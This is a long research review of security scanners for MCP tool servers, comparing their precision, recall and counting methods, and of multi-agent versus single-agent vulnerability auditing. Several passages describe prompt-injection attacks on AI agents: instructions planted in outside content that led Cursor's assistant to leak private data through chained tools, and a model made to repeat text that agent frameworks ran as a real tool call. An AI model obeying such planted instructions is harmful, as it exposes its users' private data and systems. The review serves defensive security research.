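SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. About 31% of the reports concern chains of tools. Chains account for 46% of the reports of faulty access control but only 8% of those of server-side request forgery, where one tool that fetches a web address is usually enough. These figures count reported findings, most of which nobody has tested.

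Zha and colleagues estimated how many reports were correct by checking a random sample of 100 servers, stratified by where they had found each server and its programming language. They confirmed 124 of the 150 reports on these servers, a precision of 82.67%, including 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. Some of the other 26 reports may also be correct, because a few tests failed for lack of a login or a storage service.

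The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 89% for overall precision. They calculated it as if the reports were independent, but reports on the same server often share code and can be right or wrong together. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, especially for chains, since the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers.

A confirmed chain could still be a single-tool flaw with unnecessary steps before it. To rule this out, the researchers tried to produce each of the 19 effects with the last tool alone. They started from the same clean state with the same privileges, and varied the inputs by repeating and encoding them. None of these attempts succeeded.

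This is the study's best evidence that combinations matter, but the researchers tested only the last tool in each chain separately, and an input they didn't try might have worked. Nine of the 20 reported chains had three or four tools, and some of those might have worked with fewer.

*ChainFuzzer* reports more vulnerabilities but provides weaker evidence on this point. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications and classed 302 as requiring several tools. In these, one tool's output reached another either directly as input or through something both could use, such as a file, a database record or a cache. But they report no test of the last tool alone, and their method starts from tools whose own inputs can reach a dangerous operation, so an attacker might be able to exploit some of those tools directly.

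### Four other scanners on the same servers

Zha and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same copies of the 100 servers. One of them, Semgrep, is a static analyzer that searches code for risky patterns. The last comparison used Grok-4-fast, the model that does most of SCAN-MCP's reasoning, without slices, checks or questions about pairs of tools.

| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed | Precision |
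|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 82.67% |
| Grok-4-fast alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 50.79% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | none reported | 36.65% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | none reported | 19.15% |
| Cisco's scanner | 0 of 2 | none reported | 0% |

Semgrep often flagged dangerous functions that an attacker could not reach or misuse. AI-Infra-Guard reported harmless behavior as flaws, for example ordinary error messages as information leaks. Grok-4-fast on its own sometimes proposed chains whose tools had nothing in common that could carry the attack.

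Cisco's scanner checked for tools that do not match their descriptions. Cisco's example is an email tool that secretly copies every message to an outsider. A tool that runs commands unsafely may fully match its description. But Cisco also lists unsafe handling of user input among the problems this mode detects, so the comparison is at least partly fair.

Semgrep's low score also shows how much the standard of proof matters. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* used Semgrep and reported a precision of 90%, but that study ran it only on the tools' code, judged the results by reading the code, and counted servers instead of individual reports. Zha and colleagues required each reported effect to occur on a running server.

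That requirement probably favored SCAN-MCP, whose reports come with a proof of concept. Semgrep only points to suspicious code, so a tester has to devise an attack before testing the warning. If the tester fails to find a working attack, a real flaw counts as unconfirmed.

### Flaws that SCAN-MCP missed

SCAN-MCP had the highest precision and the most confirmed findings, but the other scanners found many flaws it did not report. The table covers only confirmed single-tool flaws.

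| Other scanner | Found by both | Found only by the other scanner | Found only by SCAN-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 22 | 5 | 83 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 27 | 43 | 78 |
| Grok-4-fast alone | 14 | 44 | 91 |

AI-Infra-Guard raised far more false alarms than SCAN-MCP, but it also found 70 confirmed flaws, 43 of which SCAN-MCP did not report. Anyone who wanted a thorough audit of these servers would have had good reason to run both.

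The last row is more surprising because both systems used the same model. Grok-4-fast alone found 44 flaws that SCAN-MCP did not report. Together, the two systems confirmed at least 149 single-tool flaws on the 100 servers, so SCAN-MCP's recall for such flaws was at most 70%.

Some of the misses are due to the filters, which are rules that require evidence from the code and look for known kinds of operations. Zha and colleagues tested SCAN-MCP without the filters, and also without each of two other parts.

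| Version | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 82.67% |
| Without filters | 141 of 423 | 27 of 96 | 32.37% |
| Without slices | 46 of 215 | 0 of 0 | 21.40% |
| Without links between tools | 105 of 130 | 0 of 0 | 80.77% |

Without the filters, SCAN-MCP confirmed everything the full system confirmed, plus 36 more single-tool flaws and eight more chains. These 44 extra flaws come from a different comparison than the 44 that Grok-4-fast found alone, and the published totals do not show how much the two groups overlap.

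Finding the extra flaws added 369 reports, of which about one in eight was correct. A developer who has to check every report by hand may prefer to keep the filters. If a machine could run the proofs of concept, as VIPER-MCP does for single tools, dropping the filters would make more sense because the tests would remove the false alarms. *Agent Smith in Action* suggests automating some of these tests in future, with people handling unusual setups and unclear results.

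The slices mattered more than the filters. Without the slices, SCAN-MCP had lower precision than Grok-4-fast alone and reported no chains. The later steps evidently depend on having the right code for each tool.

### Why recall stays unknown

The 70% figure is an upper limit, because all five scanners may have missed other flaws. Zha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every flaw in the 100 servers, and they tested only what the scanners had reported.

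Capture-recapture might seem to offer a way around this. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals from a first catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) discusses applying the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, and cites a system that used it on language-model audits of web applications. With two scanners, the share of the first scanner's findings that the second also found is an estimate of the second's recall.

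For SCAN-MCP, the estimates contradict each other:

- SCAN-MCP found 22 of Semgrep's 27 flaws, which suggests a recall of 81% and about 129 single-tool flaws in total.
- It found 27 of AI-Infra-Guard's 70, which suggests 39% and about 272 flaws.
- It found 14 of the 58 from Grok-4-fast alone, which suggests 24% and about 435 flaws.

The first estimate must be wrong, since two of the scanners together had already confirmed 149 flaws. The method assumes that a scanner is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other scanner found it. Semgrep and SCAN-MCP both search for familiar dangerous functions, so they tend to find the same flaws, and the estimated total is too low. If two scanners specialize in different kinds of flaws, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high. The other two estimates may be too high for this reason.

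Low overlap is not unusual. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared language-model agents with the security company Snyk's static analyzer on JavaScript code and found that they caught different weaknesses. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the command injections that the analyzer reported, but only half of the path traversals. The list of flaws also came from a scanner here, so the percentages measure agreement with that scanner rather than recall.

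Tests on known flaws avoid this problem. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) tests its detector, MCP-BiFlow, on confirmed vulnerabilities in tool servers, and Zha and colleagues suggest building artificial servers with labeled flaws, including chains.

### How far the sample can be trusted

SCAN-MCP's developers also judged whether its reports and those of its competitors were correct. Requiring an observed effect limits how much their preferences could influence the results, but testers still had to decide how to set up each server and how long to keep trying. Zha and colleagues have released code and video demonstrations of three cases, so outsiders can check part of the work.

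Manual testing also limits how many reports anyone can confirm. At 15 minutes each, testing all 27,123 would take one person about 6,800 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Matching the 90,200 tools to their code would take one machine an estimated 10.5 days and cost $631 in model use.

The 95% precision for chains may not apply to very large servers or to servers written in languages other than Python and TypeScript. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of the chain reports in the full scan but none of the 20 in the sample. The model has to judge thousands of pairs on such a server, so it has many more chances to report a link that doesn't exist. All 20 sampled reports also came from Python and TypeScript servers.

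Finally, the servers date from April to July 2025, more than a year before publication. Developers may have fixed some of the flaws since, and many newer servers are missing from the sample. *Unsafe by Flow*, published in May 2026, gathered 63,639 different repositories from three directories, about six times as many as SCAN-MCP examined.

### Chains across servers

SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within one server, although users often connect several. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 servers for the three capabilities that make data theft possible: reading outside text, reading private data and sending data out. Only two had all three, so an attacker who wants to steal data this way will usually need tools from different servers.

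Zhao and colleagues then built ten such chains, nine of which combined tools from different servers. They planted instructions in outside content, gave an assistant in the code editor Cursor a routine request to read it, and let the assistant act without asking for approval. They ran each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that always failed combined tools with little connection to each other, including one for music collections. In further tests of one chain, the attack never succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 but usually succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

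Two of the MCP project's own reference servers, Git and Filesystem, had a flaw that appeared when they were combined. According to *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, the Git server did not check which folders it was working in. An attacker who could influence what the assistant read could use this server to delete files and, if the user had also connected the Filesystem server, to run code on the user's computer. Cyata reported the missing checks in June 2025, and the report was closed the next day as informative. Anthropic reopened it after a second report in July demonstrated code execution, and fixed the problems in December. A scan of the Git server alone could have found the missing checks, but the code execution also required a way to write files, which the Git server did not provide.

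## Scans of thousands of servers and why their counts disagree

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that existing security scanners flag 96.89% of tool servers as risky. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* used servers collected a year earlier and reported that 833 of 67,057 were vulnerable, or about 1.2%. Most of this gap comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

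Chen and colleagues evaluated the scanners as well as the servers. They gathered 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique. Many servers don't start on a new machine without the right software and settings, so the researchers had a team of agents install each one, diagnose any failures and fix them. More than 37,000 servers ran well enough to test, and the researchers tested them with real protocol messages. Fewer than half of the alerts they checked by hand were correct, and the scanners clearly disagreed. The 96.89% figure therefore reflects how readily scanners raise an alert and is weak evidence of how many servers have a flaw.

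The 833 servers came from MCPInspect, which applies Semgrep's ready-made rules to the tools' code and does not use a language model.

### Percentages of different things

The 1.2% figure is too low even by MCPInspect's own standard. The 67,057 servers came from six directories, but the researchers looked for vulnerable code only in the four that link to servers hosted elsewhere, mostly on GitHub. MCPInspect extracted tools from 31,058 of the servers listed in those four directories. The rest had dead links, were duplicates, had no tools, or had code it could not process. The 833 vulnerable servers are 2.7% of those 31,058, and the share ranged from 1.2% to 4.4% across the four directories.

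Servers that nobody examined can also make a scan look reassuring. Tim Schipper's MCP Observatory, a public index that grades servers, put 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk band in September 2026. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, points out that most dashboards display a server whose code nobody has read the same way as a server with no findings. His index had not read the code of about 7,900 servers. He labels 1,944 of these "insufficient evidence" because they would otherwise have received a good grade.

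Schipper's data also show how much a count depends on what is counted. His index had 45,525 safety findings, but they concerned only 17,852 servers, or 24% of the total. More than half of the findings were matches for a single code pattern of the lowest severity, so dropping that pattern would more than halve the number of findings without any change in the servers.

For the same reason, halving the 96.89% does not show that about 48% of servers are vulnerable. The researchers checked individual alerts, and one server can have several. If a server had four alerts, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 94%. But if all four came from the same misreading of the code, they would all be wrong.

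Even security companies mix up these units. Researchers at TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, had language-model agents search about 19,000 server repositories for flaws, which produced just over 15,000 candidates. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, found that 93 of 2,287 randomly chosen candidates were real flaws, or 4.1%. They multiplied this rate by the number of repositories to estimate about 770 vulnerabilities. They should have multiplied it by the number of candidates, which gives about 610. The number of vulnerable repositories would be lower still, because one repository can contain several flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws apparently came from 68 repositories.

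### The 253 flaws and what counts as one

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, October 2026) reports 253 verified flaws in 118 tool servers. The figures come from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of the same name. The 253 flaws affect 343 tools because a mistake in shared code can affect several tools.

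ToFu starts with a tool's description. For example, if the description says an input is a file inside the user's workspace, the tool should refuse a path that leads outside it. GPT-4.1 reads the description, chooses suitable checks from a collection of 74, and writes the first test inputs. A fuzzer then calls the tool directly for 60 seconds with many variations of these inputs. Hooks record which files the tool opens, which addresses it contacts and which commands it runs. If these records are inconclusive, ToFu checks whether the tool accepted an input it should have rejected.

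Ananto and colleagues stress that fixed code, not the language model, determines whether a tool has broken a rule. But for checks of the second kind, GPT-4.1 also writes the rule for whether the tool should reject the input. If that rule is too strict, a correctly working tool will look faulty, and a human reviewer has to notice the error.

ToFu raised 508 warnings on 147 servers. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws:

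| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Returning an attacker's text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Letting an attacker write false entries into a log | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Sending data out | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The two kinds of flaw involving displayed text and logs make up 68% of the total. They can matter, for instance when an application shows a tool's reply as a web page and runs a script hidden in it, but many scanners for tool servers do not check for them. Only 74 of the 253 flaws belong to the three kinds that VIPER-MCP covers.

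The study also assumes that an attacker can pass any value to a tool. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. The software around the model treated the repeated text as a real call and ran it with the exact values the attacker had chosen. This worked in six agent frameworks, which makes the assumption more plausible, but the researchers did not try to reach each of the 253 flaws through an assistant.

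The 118 affected servers are 43% of the 273 tested, but this share is a poor guide to servers in general because of how the researchers selected them. They began with 13,875 records and kept GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, written in Python or JavaScript. Then they kept only servers on which at least one tool had successfully processed a hostile input. They attribute the exclusions at this stage to missing passwords, missing outside services and crashes, but the rule could also have removed servers that correctly refused every hostile input. The 118 servers are 28% of the 417 on which ToFu managed to run a tool.

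Other researchers would count some of these flaws differently, or not at all. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed more than half of the warnings they reviewed as irrelevant in context. These included flaws in servers on the user's own computer. They argued that an attacker who can reach such a server directly has already caused a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues counted such flaws, because an attacker may reach the server through text that the assistant reads. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that some of the flaws they dismissed could be exploited.

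MCPInspect also found 516 entries in the four directories that an attacker could hijack, but its count of 833 includes an entry only if the server's code also had a flaw. Of the 516, 212 pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and 304 to old names of renamed accounts. Anyone could register those names and publish a malicious server under a familiar entry.

### Six scanners on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues also ran five other systems on the same 273 servers, which removes differences in the choice of servers. The last column below, calculated from their totals, shows how many of the servers ToFu flagged each scanner would also have flagged if it had picked its servers at random.

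| Scanner | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | 118 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reviewing each tool | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL with general security queries | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis only | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| VIPER-MCP, after attacks through an agent | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Cisco's scanner | 46 | 23 | 20 |

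ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number of servers but often disagreed on which ones. Claude did not flag 47 of the 118 servers that ToFu flagged. The servers that Cisco's scanner flagged overlapped with ToFu's hardly more than a random selection would have.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. ToolFuzz tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly from its documentation, so many of its findings are ordinary malfunctions. Cisco's scanner looks for suspicious tool descriptions and for code that does not match its description. VIPER-MCP's code analysis and the general CodeQL scan use the same engine, but VIPER-MCP's queries cover only three kinds of flaws, and it flagged about half as many servers.

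Of the 273 servers, 206 (75%) were flagged by at least one of the six scanners, although no single scanner flagged more than 44%. Counting a server as risky if any scanner flags it inflates the share of risky servers, because each scanner adds its own false alarms. If Chen and colleagues counted this way, it would help explain their figure of 96.89%.

### Servers on the open internet

Scans of source code can't show how people set up their servers. In *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla looked for servers running on the internet in July 2026. He collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including records of website certificates, software directories and search engines for connected devices. He then sent each address the opening message of the protocol and kept those that gave a valid reply. He found 640 servers in four rounds over nine days. The search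 engine Censys had estimated in May that there were more than 21,000, so he reached only a small fraction.

Padilla was able to test 414 of the servers with his own program, Corvus, which sends hostile but harmless inputs and compares the responses with normal ones. It also requests the list of tools twice to see whether a server changes its descriptions. Corvus gives each finding a confidence score, and Padilla reviewed the high-scoring ones by hand. For the most serious, he also ran a separate proof of concept against the live server. He reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers through GitHub's advisory system. At publication, 19 were public, and he was holding back the other 49 to give the developers time to fix them.

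One flaw was a SQL injection in a tool that searches a collection of documents. Padilla added a condition that is always true to the search text, and the response became much larger, which indicates that the database ran his condition as part of the query. The evidence for another flaw is weaker. He gave a tool the internal address from which cloud servers obtain their credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. This suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but a failed attempt can also be slow. Padilla chose not to retrieve any credentials, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could.

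The study's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to log in and grant access. Some of these servers used other protection, such as an API key, although Padilla at one point calls the whole group unauthenticated. In one round, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. He published this number for no other round.

He also counted 687 tools, identified by their names and descriptions, that offered to run shell commands without a login. Such a tool may be doing just what its owner wants on a laptop, but on an open server it would let strangers run commands on the operator's machine. The same tool could therefore reasonably pass a scan of its source code but be flagged as dangerous in a scan of the live server.

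Counts of live servers also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on July 21, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many servers on these platforms are short-lived experiments, though a few may have disappeared because their developers fixed them.

Running local copies of servers avoids this problem, but many servers won't start. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to start 7,222 local servers. They succeeded with 86% of the Python servers and 73% of those written for Node, the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser, but only 12% of the Rust servers. Results from tests like this therefore mostly describe Python and JavaScript servers.

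### From a warning to a working attack

The standard of proof can change a count by a factor of almost 30. In Oliveira and Fiser's study, a Gemini agent flagged 17,558 flaws, even though its instructions told it not to report every potential problem. The same model then reviewed the list and kept just over 15,000. The researchers drew their sample of 2,287 from these, and an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of the 438, which matches the estimate of about 610 real flaws in the full list. No person reviewed the other 1,849 candidates in the sample, so nobody knows how many real flaws the Haiku agent rejected.

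Huang, Tang and colleagues report two very different counts from one project. Their system, MCP-FSD, looks for tools that can open files they have no reason to open. At first, it flagged 787 of 4,806 servers, or 16.4%, because they could access files although their stated purpose was something else. The researchers call this a coarse signal, since a server that stores notes, for instance, has good reason to write files. For selected candidates, MCP-FSD planted a file of fake credentials outside the folders that the tool needs, and ran three tests:

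1. It attacked the tool without restrictions, and the reply had to contain the fake credentials.
2. It confined the server to the necessary folders, and a normal request still had to work.
3. It repeated the attack under the same restrictions, and the credentials had to stay hidden.

The study reports that 150 instances passed. The second and third tests also show that the proposed restriction would stop the attack without breaking the tool, which makes these results especially useful to developers. Whether a file was really off limits still depends on the researchers' judgment, because a language model drafted the list of necessary folders.

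When testing every warning is impractical, researchers can check a sample and correct the total. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) did this for a census of tool servers. One person checked 294 of the scanner's findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 56% correct. The study then corrected each class separately. Applying 56% to the whole total would be less accurate, because a common class with many false alarms would distort the result.

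The definition of a successful attack also affects tests of scanners. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes a September 2026 test in which researchers inserted malicious changes into 31 real servers. Cisco's scanner, using only its offline rules, had a recall of 15.9% and a false positive rate of 16.3%. When testing their own detectors, the researchers counted a session as malicious only if the attack had a visible effect, and most sessions where the malicious change had no such effect counted as harmless. If they scored Cisco's scanner the same way, some of its false alarms were correct warnings about servers that had been tampered with, though that would not improve its low recall.

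The table sets the main counts beside the evidence for them.

| Scan | Servers examined | Count | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scanners, tested by Chen and colleagues | Collection of 64,611 | 96.89% of servers | A scanner's alert; fewer than half of sampled alerts correct |
| MCP Observatory, run by Schipper | 74,101 indexed, 66,212 with code read | 17,852 servers | An automatic finding |
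| First agent used by Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 | 17,558 flaws | A language model's judgment; people confirmed 93 of a later sample of 2,287 |
| MCP-FSD, first stage | 4,806 | 787 servers | File access that does not fit the server's category |
| MCPInspect | 31,058 | 833 servers | A match with a code pattern; 37 of 41 checked servers correct |
| SCAN-MCP, by Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | 27,123 reports | A written proof of concept; people reproduced 124 of 150 |
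| Corvus, in *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | 68 flaws | Response of a live server, reviewed by one person |
| ToFu, by Ananto and colleagues | 273 | 253 flaws | Broken rule observed in a test, then reviewed by hand |
| MCP-FSD, final stage | Selected candidates | 150 instances | Attack run with and without restrictions |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 | 106 new flaws | Attack through an agent with a visible effect |

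Scans that require stricter proof of a flaw generally report fewer flaws, but this does not explain all the differences between their counts. ToFu and VIPER-MCP both observed what happened inside running servers, yet ToFu found nearly one flaw per server and VIPER-MCP found fewer than three per thousand servers.

VIPER-MCP's own results also depend heavily on which servers it scans. When Ananto and colleagues ran it on their 273 servers, it confirmed flaws in 11 (4%), about 15 times the rate in its GitHub scan. They had already removed servers that would not run, and they describe a flaw as confirmed when an attack reached the dangerous operation, whereas the GitHub figure counts only new flaws with a visible effect.

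## Whether several agents find more than one

MCPSafetyScanner divides an audit among a hacker, an auditor and a supervisor, but Radosevich and Halloran, who built it, didn't show that this division helps. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested the scanner with one of these agents removed, and none of the experiments below did either. Tests of the other scanners don't isolate the effect of dividing the work. Sun and colleagues weakened parts of VIPER-MCP's search but kept its roles. When Zha and colleagues compared SCAN-MCP with Grok-4-fast alone, they removed the code slices and automatic checks as well as the separate stages. The best evidence comes from related tasks, such as hacking websites and reviewing source code.

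### What a team could gain and lose

A long audit fills a model's context window with old web pages, tool outputs and failed attempts. In a team, each agent can keep a shorter history. Each can also have instructions and reference material for one kind of flaw. A reviewer that has not seen another agent's reasoning may judge that agent's findings more independently. According to *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that attack software to find its weaknesses, teams are better at long-range planning than single agents.

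Giving each agent a separate history probably matters little for MCPSafetyScanner, which does not read source code. The version of GPT-4o it used accepts up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), and a list of 35 tools should need far fewer.

Teams also spend tokens on instructions and on messages to each other. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for what remains when the total budget is fixed:

tokens per call = (total budget − overhead) ÷ (agents × rounds)

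Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and each agent has an overhead of 5,000. A single agent has 95,000 tokens left for its work. Three agents have about 28,000 each, or about 14,000 per turn if each takes two turns. In practice they would have even less, because the overhead grows as agents reread earlier messages.

Messages can also lose information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

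I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes, so an ideal single agent that reads all the material does at least as well as a team that relies on summaries. Real models use long texts imperfectly, which leaves room for a team to help.

The argument also does not apply to an agent that runs a new test, because the result was not in C and can tell the agent something new. A reviewer that only rereads the evidence can still correct mistakes in reasoning. Any gain from a team could therefore come from the extra agents or from an added check against running code.

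Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations with equal computing resources. Agents that worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, versus 4.4 when a central agent checked their work. MCPSafetyScanner's supervisor only merges the agents' findings and does not check them.

### A planner and specialists on 14 web flaws

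Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues found a large benefit from teamwork in an early experiment, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024). A planner explored a website and decided what to attack. A manager then called on six agents, most of them specialists in one kind of attack, such as SQL injection. Each agent had a browser, a command line and five or six documents on its subject. The targets were 14 real flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agents received no description of them.

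With five attempts per flaw, the team exploited 42% of the flaws, twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent. The test set was small, so this means about six flaws compared with three. Individual attempts by the team succeeded 18% of the time, 4.3 times as often as the single agent's.

The team cost $4.39 per attempt, or about $24 per success. Zhu and colleagues do not give a cost for the single agent without descriptions, but an earlier agent given descriptions cost $3.52 per attempt. Higher spending is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. An added check can't explain it either, because the single agent also attacked running websites, and people judged whether it and the team succeeded.

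Planning mattered most. When the researchers called specialists at random, without the planner and manager, the success rate per attempt fell 13-fold. Replacing the specialists with one general agent cut the success rate by about half, and so did removing the documents. A single agent could use the same documents, so the gain from the documents may not require a team.

The planner helped because a single GPT-4 agent that had tried one kind of attack had trouble going back to try another. This was a 2024 model, and newer models may need less help switching attacks.

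### A mock court for source code

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) tests VulTrial, a system in which agents argue about whether a function is vulnerable without running the code. One agent acts as a security researcher and lists possible flaws, another defends the code as its author, a moderator summarizes both sides, and a review board decides.

The test set contained 435 pairs of very similar C or C++ functions, one vulnerable and one sound. The main measure was the number of pairs in which the system judged both functions correctly. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages. In a reversed pair, the system flagged only the sound function.

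| | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Vulnerable functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GPT-4o | 40 | 29 | 83 | 72 | $8.10 |
| Mock court, GPT-3.5 | 68 | 62 | 108 | 102 | $7.46 |
| Mock court, GPT-4o | 81 | 50 | 260 | 229 | About $32 |

With GPT-4o, the court judged twice as many pairs correctly as the single agent, at about four times the cost. But it also flagged three times as many functions, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. Half the functions in the test were vulnerable, and about 53% of the court's warnings were correct, almost the same as for the single agent. When the court flagged only one function in a pair, it chose the right one 62% of the time, compared with 58% for the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

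Widyasari and colleagues also point out that the court running on the cheaper GPT-3.5 beat a single GPT-4o agent for slightly less money. This is close to an equal-cost comparison, but the court flagged 108 vulnerable functions and 102 sound ones, so its warnings were almost useless for telling the two apart.

The adversarial role seems to restrain over-reporting. In a version with a specially trained moderator, removing the code's author raised the share of pairs in which the system flagged both functions from 35% to 64%. More debate did not help. The share of pairs judged correctly fell from 22% after one round to 19% after three. It is unclear from this experiment whether the moderator is necessary, because the published results without it are identical to those of a different experiment, probably due to a copying error.

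How a team combines its agents' verdicts can matter as much as their roles. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) used four agents to examine security, correctness, performance and style, and flagged code if either the security or the correctness agent objected. Recall rose from 65.7% with the security agent alone to 82.7% with the full team. But the team also flagged 85% of the samples in which developers had already fixed the flaw, so a warning did not help distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. Each sample cost $0.46 to check.

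### The MAPTA score that came from one agent

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system for testing web applications. A coordinator plans the attack, and sandbox agents carry out parts of it. MAPTA also has a validation agent, which MCPSafetyScanner lacks, that runs each proof of concept and reports whether it worked.

MAPTA is best known for solving 80 of the 104 challenges in the XBOW benchmark, a collection of deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each application hides a secret text, called a flag, that a successful attacker can retrieve. The whole test cost $21.38. David and Gervais used only the coordinator for this test, with the flag taking the place of the validation agent, so the score is evidence of what one agent can do.

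The full team of agents examined ten real open-source applications and found 19 flaws in six of them, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. Running each proof of concept makes these findings more credible, but the researchers did not try a single agent on the same applications or remove the validation agent, so the test does not show how much the extra agents or the validation contributed.

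Other researchers have nevertheless treated the benchmark score as the result of a team of agents. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the same benchmark with the same model, GPT-5, and no security-specific additions. It solved 70 challenges (67.3%) in each of two passes, and they attribute MAPTA's lead of 9.6 percentage points to its more specialized design. The use of multiple agents can't explain that lead, but MAPTA's higher reasoning setting may have contributed, since Codex ran at medium effort.

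Repeating the single-agent run closed the gap. Codex solved 81 different challenges across two passes, one more than MAPTA, though the passes cost about $55 in total. It solved only 59 challenges in both passes, so a reader comparing one run of each system could easily mistake luck for an advantage of the design.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, running 13 systems on a single model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, with tasks from the same benchmark. Three single-agent designs ranked among the top six on easy and medium tasks. Two general coding agents with simple prompts also beat most of the specialized systems. Teams had an advantage on hard tasks, where most used fewer tokens per call than single agents because each agent handled only part of the history.

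### Ten reviewers and one test

If every agent runs on the same model, a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an audit of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered ones and comparing the responses. All ten reviewing agents confirmed it. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that should have differed were identical, so the flaw did not exist.

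The reviewers all made the same wrong assumption about what happens when an altered message has valid padding by chance. Adding more reviewers who shared it would only have made the report look more certain.

Agents can also be wrong when they unanimously reject a finding. They dismissed a real flaw in lcms2, a color-management library, because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller file, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes that triggered the flaw. The flaw later received a CVE.

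Agarwal's later procedure assigns some agents to refute each candidate, adds a reviewer from a different model family, and requires a practical test where possible. It rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. He did not remove these parts one at a time, and his methods changed during the project, so the results can't show which part was responsible. The OpenSSL case does show that a test can catch an error that reviewers agree on.

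### Experiments that separate agents from checks

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to vary the number of agents and the check independently. Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026), in *Beyond QASecClaw*, did this with eight small Java programs, four of which contained a defect. They gave a model a warning about each program and asked whether the warning was safe to dismiss. Either one instance of the model answered, or five instances with different specialist instructions voted.

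In half of the conditions, a fixed rule blocked any dismissal that a formal verifier's results did not support. The verifier, JBMC, checks how the code behaves for every input in a given range. The table shows how many defects each version wrongly dismissed in three runs.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Five specialists | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

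The improvement came entirely from the check, not from the extra specialists. With 50 instances, the model used 49 times as many tokens and still dismissed nearly every defect. But the test was narrow, because it used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the instances did not exchange messages. The verifier alone also judged all eight programs correctly, so the model could not improve on its result.

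Another of their experiments suggests that a fixed rule, rather than the model, should interpret the verifier's output where possible. On 32 tasks, showing the model the raw output raised its correct verdicts from an average of 12.7 to 22, but also raised its wrong verdicts from 1 to 7. A fixed procedure that also replayed the failures on a running Java system gave 26 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and left 6 tasks undecided.

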